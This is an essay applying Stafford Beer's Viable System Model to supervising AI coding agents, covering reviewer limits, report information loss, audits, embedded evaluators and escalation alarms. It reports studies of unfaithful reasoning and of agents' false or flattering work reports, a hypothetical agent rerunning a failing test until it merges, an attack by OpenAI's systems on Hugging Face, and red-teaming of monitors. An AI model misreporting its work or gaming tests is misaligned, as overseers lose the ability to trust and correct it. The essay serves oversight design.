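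Beer would probably have asked for less, since he held that one can understand what function a black box performs without opening it. Managers have always relied on foremen without being able to follow their every decision. The regress is harmless in practice if each step leaves the supervisor with less to regulate. A reviewer that makes the same kinds of mistake every day can meet that condition, because its supervisor can learn to recognize them and correct the reviewer's instructions once instead of judging 4,000 changes. The condition may not hold if the reviewer's mistakes vary with each new model or each odd phrase in the code.

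The ten people's capacity may also fall. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which using AI while learning a new programming library weakened developers' grasp of the library's concepts and their ability to read and debug code. If the same happens to reviewers who rely on AI, each may no longer be able to judge 20 changes a day.

### A reviewer with three possible verdicts

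One reply to the regress is to restrict the reviewer to three outputs: accept, reject and escalate to a person. One of Beer's aphorisms is that you can calculate the variety a black box may generate without entering it. For a single change, this reviewer's variety is 3. It can't rewrite code, give the agents instructions or hide a decision in a page of prose. The company can adjust it until it escalates no more than, say, 150 changes a day. The ten people can then read all of those and use their other 50 readings for a sample of accepted changes, which is work for the audit channel.

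These are real advantages, but they have more to do with what the reviewer can do than with whether it is right. The reviewer might accept a sound change that it understood or a faulty one that it didn't, and the two verdicts look identical to whoever oversees it. Limiting the reviewer to three verdicts makes each one simple, but 4,000 verdicts in a day can still form 3⁴⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so the day's work as a whole is not simple.

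A bare "reject" also gives the coding agent little information about what is wrong, so the agent may just resubmit a slightly different version. If each version of a faulty change has an independent one-in-five chance of acceptance, the fault has a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts. Escalating any change after its second rejection would help, as would pointing to the faulty line. Beer observed that a short message such as a map reference can lead its reader to a great deal of detail, whereas an order to cut all costs by 10% cannot.

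A more serious objection is that the reviewer may make the same errors as the agents it reviews. The figure of 64 faults found out of 80 assumed that the reviewer notices 80% of faults, a rate that a company might estimate by planting known faults in its code. But the coding agents have already corrected the faults they noticed in their own work, so the remaining faults are disproportionately ones they cannot detect. If the reviewer runs on the same language model, it may miss many of the same faults. At a detection rate of 40%, 48 faults a day would pass instead of 16.

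Adding a second reviewer runs into the same problem. If both miss a share m of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and no correlation, 4% of the faults, or about 3 of the 80, get past both reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, or about 10. If the reviewers always miss the same faults, the second catches nothing new, and all 16 that the first missed get through. A reviewer built on another supplier's model might lower the correlation, but models that learned from much the same code could still miss some of the same faults.

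We can't tell from existing measurements how large this overlap is. The reversal rate was stable at the company He and colleagues studied, but a fault that both the author and the reviewer miss leads to a reversal only if someone else notices it. He and colleagues point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. Until researchers have measured the overlap, a company has no good reason to treat acceptance by an AI reviewer as equivalent to a reading by one of its ten people.

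### The missing unit

The axiom states an equality, but there is no agreed way to measure its two sides. Beer called requisite variety "the quantifiable unit involved at all times", but for the software company the quantity depends on which differences the reviewer counts. If each change is either sound or faulty, a day's work has a variety of 4,000 bits. If the reviewer distinguishes eight conditions for each change, the variety is 12,000 bits. Beer also noted that the states of a system are not equally likely. Claude Shannon's measure of information takes this into account, and because only 2% of the changes are faulty, it reduces the 4,000 bits to about 570.

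The other side of the equation is harder to measure, because it isn't clear how many bits a permission absorbs, or how to add those to the bits absorbed by a house style and a customer's complaint. Even the 5% coverage figure depends on the unit counted. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question staff about whole "contributions", each of which may consist of hundreds of changes with a common purpose. If the day's 4,000 changes amounted to 20 contributions, the ten people could discuss them all by taking two each, but they would still have read only 5% of the changes.

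The axiom is therefore more useful as a guide to what to check than as a calculation. When the agents' output triples, something on the vertical side must change, and a manager can go through the six channels to find out what. But the manager can't add up the channels to show that they are sufficient.

Beer's answer was that managers need not measure variety while a loop is working. Each side then reports, in effect, only that it is all right, and managers should look for early signs that the balance is becoming unstable. He told his students about Julio María Sanguinetti, the president of Uruguay, who asked every day for figures on bus ticket sales, milk sales and electricity use. When electricity use jumped, Sanguinetti concluded that people were going back to work, about nine months before the newspapers reported that his policies were succeeding.

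Some AI developers are moving towards this kind of supervision. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a stage at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception". This works only if a lack of reported problems means that all is well, but in code review it may just mean that a tired person clicked "approve". The software company could look for its own equivalent of bus tickets, such as comments per 1,000 lines or the share of approvals without comment. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using measures like these to decide when to investigate more closely, but warn that steady figures are no evidence that people understand the code and that falling figures don't prove that they don't.

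## What is lost when information passes from one layer to the next?

Monitoring by exception works only if news of trouble from the agents reaches the people above them. Beer's first principle of organisation concerns the amounts of variety at the two ends of a loop, and three more concern the path between those ends. Their exact wording is in the *Glossary of rules for the viable system*, an appendix to his 1989 paper.

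The second principle requires each channel between management, operations and environment, in either direction, to be able to carry more relevant information in a given time than its sender generates in that time. Whenever information crosses a boundary, something has to re-encode it, such as a report form or a summarising model. Beer called this a transducer, and the third principle requires its variety to at least equal that of the channel. The fourth principle requires the first three to hold over time without gaps or lags.

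Beer told his students about a steel company that wanted its salesmen to report on their customers' reliability and future orders. To give them time, it enlarged the sales force by about 20%, which increased the channel's capacity. The company punched the reports on to cards and shelved them, and nobody knew what to do with them. The salesmen soon noticed, and Beer spent an afternoon on the beach with the best of them, who was filling in the forms with invented figures. The transducer had failed, so the extra capacity was wasted and the reports soon became worthless. Beer later got the system working, but nobody believed it.

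The second principle counts only information that matters for choosing a response. This leaves room for summaries, which the third principle seems to forbid if taken literally, because a summary has less variety than the thing it summarises. A designer can decide what information management needs, deliberately attenuate the rest, and then check that no boundary removes anything management needs.

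### What no later step can restore

Information theory explains why the boundaries deserve this attention. Let X be what happened, Y a report about it, and Z a summary written from Y alone. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and its proof is short. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

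I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The second term, I(X; Z | Y), is zero because Z adds nothing about X for somebody who already has Y. The last term, I(X; Y | Z), can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

Beer came close to this inequality when he wrote that "high-variety channels cannot enhance low-variety inputs". His exception was a message like a map reference, which the inequality also allows because the reader has a second source, the map. A report that links to a line of the agent's log works the same way if the reader can open the log. The inequality also doesn't measure convenience, and for a person with ten minutes, a good summary may be far more useful than the log behind it.

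Suppose each of the 25 agents on the software company's payments team reports red, amber or green. Their reports can form 3²⁵ patterns, about 847 billion, so they can carry up to 39.6 bits. A single colour for the whole team can carry at most 1.58 bits.

The information lost depends on how the team's colour is chosen. Suppose a team has 25 agents, each independently green 90% of the time, amber 8% and red 2%. If the team takes the colour of its worst agent, green stands for exactly one pattern of agent colours, amber for about 34 million and red for all the others. The team is then red about 40% of the time and green only 7%, and people will probably learn to ignore red. If the team takes its most common colour instead, it is practically always green, so the colour carries almost no information. Beer's test for company mission statements, that a sentence is not worth saying if nobody could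 argue the opposite, applies here too.

Software in higher layers can't identify which agent was red from the team's colour alone. But the team could send the number of its worst agent along with the colour. Together they take at most 6.2 bits, and the engineering manager would know where to look.

### One refund, six records

Suppose a payments agent changes the refund code to retry when the bank is slow to reply. A test for duplicate refunds fails twice, then passes on the third run. The agent merges the change because an old comment in the code describes the test as unreliable. Some shoppers then get their refund twice.

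| Record | What it contains | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | Everything that affected the decision | Nothing, but people can read very little of it |
| Stated reasoning | The third run passed, so the failures were probably a matter of timing | The influence of the old comment |
| Action log | Three test runs, an edit and a merge | Why the agent went ahead |
| AI-written summary | Refund timeouts fixed, all tests pass | The two failures |
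| Dashboard | Payments: green | The change and the agent that made it |
| Board paper | AI maintenance is on track | The payments team |

The software that runs the agent writes the log, so the log may contain things that the reasoning leaves out, and vice versa. The first three records are therefore not a strict chain. The dashboard and the board paper usually depend only on the record before them, and when they do, the inequality applies in full.

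### How much does stated reasoning leave out?

Researchers measure the first loss by planting hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding misleading hints such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint. The reasoning did so in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Across all the models, the rate was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

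These percentages depend heavily on the classifier used. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest classifier required the reasoning to treat the hint as a reason for the answer, while the others accepted looser acknowledgement. One model ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. The loss is clearly substantial, but a company shouldn't choose a model based on a single published figure.

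*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large models using probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy factual questions, the probes could predict the answer long before a monitor could from the written reasoning. The answer was in effect already settled, but the model kept writing as though it weren't. On difficult science questions, the text looked more like genuine reasoning.

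More is lost between the reasoning and the visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The reasoning-only share ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. The exact shares are rough because some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", could appear by chance in a long text.

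A company that rents its model from a supplier may not see the model's reasoning at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the raw text, and some Anthropic models leave the reasoning out by default. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) had to judge Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models on summarised reasoning, because Anthropic's interface returned nothing else. In Beer's terms, the supplier has put a transducer on the boundary between itself and the customer, and the customer can't check what it removes.

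### How much do agents' reports leave out?

The hint studies used exam questions, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied ordinary programming work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, they analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. The typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

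Much of this loss is harmless, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. It is more worrying that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. The measure is coarse because most reports contain few claims. But if the pattern is right, reports are least informative about the departures a supervisor would most want to know about.

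Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested whether the omissions matter. They wrote questions about what had happened in each of 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A language model answering the same 4,799 questions scored 52.0% with the agent's reports, 73.6% with everything shown on the terminal screen and 92.7% with the full record. The gap remained at the end of 30 successful repairs, where the scores were 57% from the reports and 92% from the full record. The gap was also about as large for a sample of questions that two other models had both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

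The largest part of the loss came from events that the reports mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. Adding another bare mention made no measurable difference. Adding evidence raised the score by 19 points, though the researchers could see the right answers when they chose that evidence. Rewriting the reports from the full record at the same length raised the score by about eight points, but left most of the gap.

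The agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. They still had the information, but a supervisor who has read only "all tests pass" has no reason to ask about two failed runs. This is one argument for also inspecting the work directly.

Reports can also contain false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. One agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the old version. Agents can make such errors without intending to mislead, which is a separate problem.

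A second AI can catch many of these claims if it has the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when it had the same log but only a general request to look for unfaithful claims. A checker that sees only the summary is in a much worse position, because a false "all tests pass" looks just like a true one. The software company's second reviewer is in this position if it reads only the first reviewer's verdicts.

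### Better reports for an overseer with two options

Information can also be lost between knowing about a problem and acting on it. Beer gives the example of psychiatrists, who have many names for illnesses but few treatments, so much of the detail in a diagnosis is lost when they choose a treatment. When Beer listed the treatments, he got as far as psychoanalysis, convulsive therapy, tranquillisers, deep narcosis and surgery, and found it difficult to continue.

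Suppose a psychiatrist can distinguish 300 conditions but has only five treatments. Identifying the condition takes 8.2 bits, and choosing a treatment takes 2.3. Illness, diagnosis and treatment form a chain like X, Y and Z, so the choice of treatment can't reflect more than 2.3 bits about the illness, however fine the diagnosis. Beer's example slightly overstates the case, because a finer diagnosis may still help the psychiatrist pick the right treatment, though further detail makes no difference once that choice is clear.

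The same is true of an engineering manager who can only approve or reject the refund change. A report that mentions the two failed tests might lead the manager to reject a change they would otherwise have wrongly approved. Ten more pages on how the bank's system handles late replies would lead to the same rejection, and the shop would still have its original problem with timeouts. The manager needs a third response, such as sending the change back with an instruction to check with the bank whether a refund has gone through before retrying it. A company that has improved its reports several times without better results should probably look at what the people reading them can do.

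### A monthly board above agents that never stop

Beer made fun of boards that gather "on the second Tuesday" of the month to hear last month's results, when the directors can only regret them. Because every loop takes some time, a reasonable reading of his fourth principle is that the delay must be short compared with the time in which the thing being regulated can change.

The software company's board does not learn of faults in time. An agent working round the clock finishes a change every 36 minutes and takes many smaller actions in between. If the board meets every 30 days and its papers close a week before the meeting, news of a fault takes 22 days on average to reach it, and 37 at worst. In 22 days the company's agents make 88,000 more changes, some of them built on the faulty one. There are also delays at lower layers. If the ten people who can judge a change go home at five on Friday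 and return at nine on Monday, the agents make about 10,700 changes in the meantime.

Late information can also make a sensible correction harmful. Suppose that the agents pass 50 more changes a day to people than the people can read, and the board orders a cut of 50. The figures at its next meeting are a month old and still show an excess of 50, so it orders the same cut again. If x is the excess in each month:

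x(next month) = x(this month) − x(last month)

The excess then runs 50, 50, 0, −50, −50, 0, 50 and so on without settling, although every order was right for the figures the board had. With current figures, the first order would have solved the problem. A board that remembered its previous order could avoid this mistake, but not if the agents' behaviour had also changed since then.

More frequent reports would not help much while the board acts only once a month. Quick corrections have to happen in faster layers, where the AI reviewer responds in minutes and the payments lead responds the same day. The board can handle questions that can wait a month, such as whether agents should be allowed to change the refund code at all.

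## What can the audit channel show that reports do not?

The summary, the dashboard and the board paper on the refund change all left out the two failed tests. An engineer who opened the change and read the agent's log would have seen them within minutes. System 3\*, the audit channel, exists for this kind of check. The engineer, acting on behalf of System 3, reads a record made before the information was left out instead of looking for it in the last report.

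In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System*, Beer wrote that no interpretation of the model is the correct one, though some are more useful than others. He also thought that some ruin it, and that users are most likely to go wrong with Systems 2 and 3\*. He didn't list the errors, but his description of 3\* as sporadic, high-variety intervention in actual operations rules out several tempting ones.

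Beer's audit is sporadic, unlike continuous monitoring. A monitoring program might check all 4,000 daily changes for a few warning signs, while an audit examines very few changes in depth. Beer's inspections may have been sporadic only because humans did them, and an AI could read all 4,000 logs in full every night. The company should probably have an AI do this, given how many false claims it can catch with access to the log. But somebody would still have to open a few logs to check the results, because they would reach System 3 as another report.

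"High-variety" excludes the checklist. An inspector who only ticks a box for "tests passed" learns no more than the dashboard shows.

The word "intervention" can mislead because it sounds like command. The auditor enters the operations and may rerun a test, but doesn't order the payments team to fix anything. If the auditor gave orders, the team would have two bosses, and the auditor would later have to judge work the auditor had ordered. Instead, the auditor reports the finding to System 3, which can change a rule or move resources. Beer drew 3\* as a loop and wanted it designed together with the two command channels. For example, if the auditor finds that agents rerun failing tests until they pass, the engineering manager can forbid merging after two failures, and later audits can check whether the rule works.

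### What twenty readings a day can find

Suppose that one of the software company's ten qualified people becomes its auditor and reads 20 merged changes a day in full, picked at random. If a share p of all changes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one of them in n readings is very nearly:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 40 faulty changes a day, p is 1%, and the day's sample has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Over 20 working days the auditor reads 400 changes, and the chance rises to 98%. If only four changes a day, or 0.1%, do serious harm, the chance of finding at least one is 2% a day and 33% over 20 days. Two times out of three, the auditor would see none of the 80 harmful changes made over those 20 days.

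A month with no faults found is therefore weak evidence. If 400 random readings turn up no faults, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.75% of changes are faulty (3 divided by 400), which could still mean up to about 30 faulty changes a day.

The chance that a random audit finds a fault hardly depends on the total number of changes. If the agents made 40,000 changes a day with the same share of faults, 20 readings would be just as likely to find one. As output grows, ordinary review covers less of it, but a random audit can still estimate the fault rate. The audit also detects common habits quickly. If agents rerun a failing test until it passes in one change out of ten, a day's sample has an 88% chance of including a case. If the company's agents resemble those whose reports contained false or unsupported claims 37% of the time, 20 readings will turn up about seven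 such reports. The audit is therefore much better at showing whether the reports can be trusted than at catching rare disasters.

The auditor can improve the odds by looking where harm is likely. Suppose a risk rule flags 400 of the 4,000 changes, for instance those that touch passwords or customer data, and three of the four harmful changes are among them. The table gives the chance of finding at least one harmful change in 20 days, first if the rule works this well and then if it flags none of the four.

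| The auditor's 20 daily readings | Three of the four are flagged | None of the four is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 33% | 33% |
| All from the flagged group | 95% | 0% |
| 15 flagged, 5 at random | 91% | 10% |

Targeting relies on the company already knowing what harm looks like. If the company is wrong about that, reading more of the flagged group will not reveal the mistake. Its knowledge is especially doubtful if the AI reviewer does the flagging, because the flagged group then leaves out whatever the reviewer misses. The five random readings are the only protection against a wrong rule, and the audit loses little by keeping them if the rule is right. They also give a straightforward estimate of the overall fault rate, which the targeted readings do not.

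### Transcripts, tests and model internals

Three existing practices could serve as a System 3\* for AI. Reading sampled transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model did and wrote) in full is the closest match to Beer's description and the only one of the three to which the sampling arithmetic applies directly.

Unannounced tests let an auditor study rare events by creating them instead of waiting for them. The software company's auditor could slip 20 changes with known faults into the queue, in a copy of the shop's code, and count how many the AI reviewer catches. If it catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. This works only if the planted faults resemble real ones and the reviewer treats them as usual, which a model that recognises tests may not do. Auditors can test monitoring systems in a similar way. In October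 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

Inspecting a model's internals reaches furthest back, to the computation itself, but the auditor needs tools to make that computation readable, and those tools are transducers that also lose information. Inspection is an audit when a researcher spends a week analyzing one puzzling decision, but it can also be continuous monitoring, a different part of the Viable System Model, as when a probe runs on every answer and raises a flag.

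### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that such testing misses both harm during a company's own use of a model and the procedures and controls around it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

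Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their publications.

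Earlier work shows what such access can reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out the estimate and the uncertainty around it, and only someone with access to the private report could notice.

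METR then had the same difficulty with its own report. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publishes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

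OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each gets the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects company statements that describe others.

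| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions. OpenAI must confirm anything learned only from employees |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests, using raw reasoning and many past transcripts | A report with redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
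| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed | Its findings, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Some lessons. The main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. Beer made the same argument for high variety. Evaluators can use an agreed list of documents to answer the questions they already have, but a conversation may raise one that nobody had thought of. OpenAI replied that no standards for such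 assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Whose audit channel is it?

In Beer's model, the position of the software company's second AI reviewer depended on who assigned the reviewer. By that criterion, all these evaluators belong to the audit channel of the company that let them in. Anthropic and OpenAI invited them and agreed the terms, and OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may enter. Goodfire's work fits easily, because its findings go mainly to the people who train the models.

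The others fit less neatly, since an audit channel reports to System 3 of its own level and these evaluators also report elsewhere. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which in Beer's terms belongs to System 5, and an edited version to the public. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank supervisor belongs to a higher level of recursion. The supervisor's authority comes from the law, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and this objection is hard to answer.

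METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to an audit of the industry. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for product releases. But the companies approved which private information METR could disclose. An industry-level audit also needs an industry-level System 3 that can act on the findings. Without one, the auditor has to publish them and hope that customers, legislators or rival companies respond.

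Embedded evaluation therefore seems best described as a company's own audit channel with a partial copy sent upwards. When METR redacts evidence from that copy, Anthropic's managers still have it, but the public can no longer check whether METR judged well. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise nobody can tell a thorough evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra also thinks evaluators should spend their time producing new evidence, because companies' present safety claims are mostly too vague to verify.

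### What the channel needs in order to work

An audit must be independent of the reporting line it checks. At the software company, neither the payments lead nor the AI reviewer should choose which payments changes the auditor reads. The log must also come from software that the agent can't alter. Money is the obvious threat to the independence of outside evaluators. METR and Transluce take no payment for the work described here, although the companies cover some of their computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges points to subtler ties, such as friendships between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. These are real weaknesses, but they haven't stopped METR from reaching unwelcome conclusions. METR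 (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

An audit needs both access and unpredictability. An auditor who can see everything, but only on days and in places agreed beforehand, will miss what happens at other times and places, even when nobody is hiding anything. If the software company's auditor picks only from changes made between nine and five on weekdays, about three quarters of the agents' work can never be selected, and a faulty job that runs at night could continue undetected for years. OpenAI's assessors work within scopes that the company has agreed in advance, so the general direction of their work is predictable. Within its chosen training run, however, METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for, so some surprise remains possible.

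Finally, the auditor has to understand the changes they read. If the auditor recognises only half of the harmful ones, the chance of catching one in 20 days falls from 33% to 18%. The company will not see the difference, because the auditor records both a missed fault and a sound change as "no problem found". METR's criticism of the February report was based on the sample size and wording of a staff survey, which a reader without training in such methods could easily have overlooked. For the software company, this means giving the audit to one of its best readers, even though that uses 20 of the 200 readings a day that all ten can manage.

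## When should an alarm skip the layers in between?

At 20 random readings a day, the software company's auditor would find one of the rare harmful changes about once every 50 working days. Serious faults need something faster, which in the Viable System Model is the algedonic signal. Beer described two easily confused routes for it. In timed escalation, the alarm moves up one level of recursion if a unit can't solve its own problem in the time allowed. In a direct call, somebody in operations contacts System 5, bypassing the managers in between.

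### Three measures of achievement

Timed escalation starts from an index of how well a unit is doing. Beer based it on three levels of achievement rather than on money, because costings cover a short period and don't show whether a manager is building up a division's resources or squandering them. Actuality is what the unit manages to do now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if it really worked at it. Potentiality is what it ought to be doing by developing its resources and removing constraints, within what people already know to be feasible.

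Suppose the payments team's agents repair 40 reported bugs a day. With the same agents and budget they could repair 60, and with better test machines and fewer restrictions they could repair 100. Then:

productivity = actuality / capability = 40/60 ≈ 0.67

latency = capability / potentiality = 60/100 = 0.6

performance = actuality / potentiality = 40/100 = 0.4

Performance is also the product of productivity and latency. Latency here means the share of its potential that the team has turned into capability, not delay. When a lower number is better, as with hours per repair, the fractions are inverted so that full achievement always equals 1.

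The extra ratios help expose a manager who games the index. Beer singled out the irresponsible cost-cutter, who raises productivity by lowering capability, for instance by letting valuable people go. If the payments lead gives up half the test machines and capability drops to 50, productivity rises to 0.8 although the team still repairs 40 bugs. An alarm on productivity alone would not go off, but latency falls to 0.5.

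This works only if the lead can't redefine potentiality as well. If the lead persuades the company that 80 repairs is the most anyone could hope for, latency becomes 0.63 and performance 0.5, so all three ratios are better than before although nothing has improved. Beer expected severe arguments over how to set capability and potentiality, but he ruled that nobody may change them arbitrarily afterwards, because the useful information is in how the ratios change. The agents could also inflate actuality by closing bug reports without repairing anything. An auditor would discover this by opening a few of the closed reports, but not by looking at the ratios.

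### Giving the unit time to recover

A computer compares each new value of an index with its history, using the kind of statistical filter that Beer's team installed in Chile. Suppose the payments team's productivity averages 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the company sets the alarm threshold three standard deviations below the average, at 0.55. If the values follow a bell curve, the index would fall below 0.55 by chance about once in 740 readings.

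On Monday the index falls to 0.50. The alert goes only to the payments team, which is a viable system and should get itself out of trouble if it can. If the index has not recovered within the agreed time, the alert automatically becomes an algedonic signal to the company. Beer made this automatic because a unit might be "too cocksure, or too lazy, or too corrupt" to mention its problem. The engineering manager then has a time limit too, and the only level above the company is the industry's regulator.

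In Chile, an alarm could pass from a plant through its enterprise, sector and branch of industry to the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if one ever reached the minister, because four levels of management would already have failed.

The higher level checks only whether the index has recovered, not what the unit is doing about the problem. When the alarm does go up, it contains the unit's own index, whereas ordinary reports to that level combine many indices. This avoids the averaging that can hide one agent's problem when its team looks healthy overall.

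Beer saw that the system could become oppressive if the time limits were wrong. He asked his teams to agree a recovery time for each index with the workers' committees, and expected people to accept automatic notification if they controlled its settings. That seems sensible for morale, but a unit that sets its own deadline may choose a generous one. The cost of waiting gives an independent check. Let h be the harm per hour, w the hours allowed, q the chance that the unit solves the problem in that time, and c the cost of interrupting the next level. Suppose the next level could stop the harm at once, while the unit would need all the time allowed. An immediate alarm then costs c. Waiting costs hw, plus c in the cases where the unit fails, so waiting is cheaper if:

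h·w < q·c

Suppose duplicate refunds lose the shop £50 an hour, the team has a 90% chance of fixing the problem within two hours, and an interruption costs £300. Waiting is right, because it loses £100 in refunds, while a 90% chance of avoiding the interruption is worth £270. If a leak of customers' data does £5,000 of damage an hour, the alarm should go up immediately.

A delay also removes many false alarms. Suppose the company tracks 500 indices and chance alone puts each out of range on 1% of days. About five would then be out on a typical day, but if the days are independent, the chance that a given index is out three days in a row is one in a million. The delay helps only with problems that last, such as a raised share of failed refunds. An agent that deletes a table of customer records does all its damage at once, and the indices may look normal again by the next reading.

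### A direct call to System 5

Beer described timed escalation in the part of *Brain of the Firm* that he added after his work in Chile. The direct call comes from an earlier chapter on corporate structure, where he wrote that in any human organisation the algedonic route takes the form of people in System 1 calling for the attention of people in System 5. Such a call stays within one level of recursion, so a payments engineer would be calling the group that decides what the company's agents may do. The main diagram in *Diagnosing the System* has the label "algedonic" near System 5, which fits a direct call but is weak evidence of how the signal travels.

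Even a direct alarm has to pass two filters before it reaches the board. Beer placed one at System 3 and the other at System 4, where a secretariat examines the alarms. The alarm skips the managers who would try to rebalance operations, but somebody still decides whether the board should see it, and that person can become the bottleneck the route was meant to avoid.

Beer's calculation about advice shows why ordinary layers are bad at passing on a warning. He imagined nine junior managers who are right 70% of the time, three seniors who are right 80% of the time and a boss who is right 90% of the time. Each senior says "yes" only if all three of their juniors do, and the boss only if all three seniors do. When "yes" is the right answer, each senior says it with a probability of 0.7³ × 0.8, or about 0.27, and the boss says it with a probability of 0.27³ × 0.9, or less than 2%.

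Beer's example was about business plans, and he conceded that he had biased it by making "yes" the right answer. But when "yes" means "this is an emergency", the case where "yes" is right is the one that matters. A company makes the same mistake if it lets an alarm through only when several AI reviewers agree.

He thought real firms escape this because juniors also talk to each other, to other seniors and to the boss. He calculated an error rate of only a third of one per cent for such a firm. But he counted three messages from the same people as three independent chances of being right, which is far too generous. He also left out false alarms, which would travel along the extra routes just as easily.

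### Dials for the Chilean public

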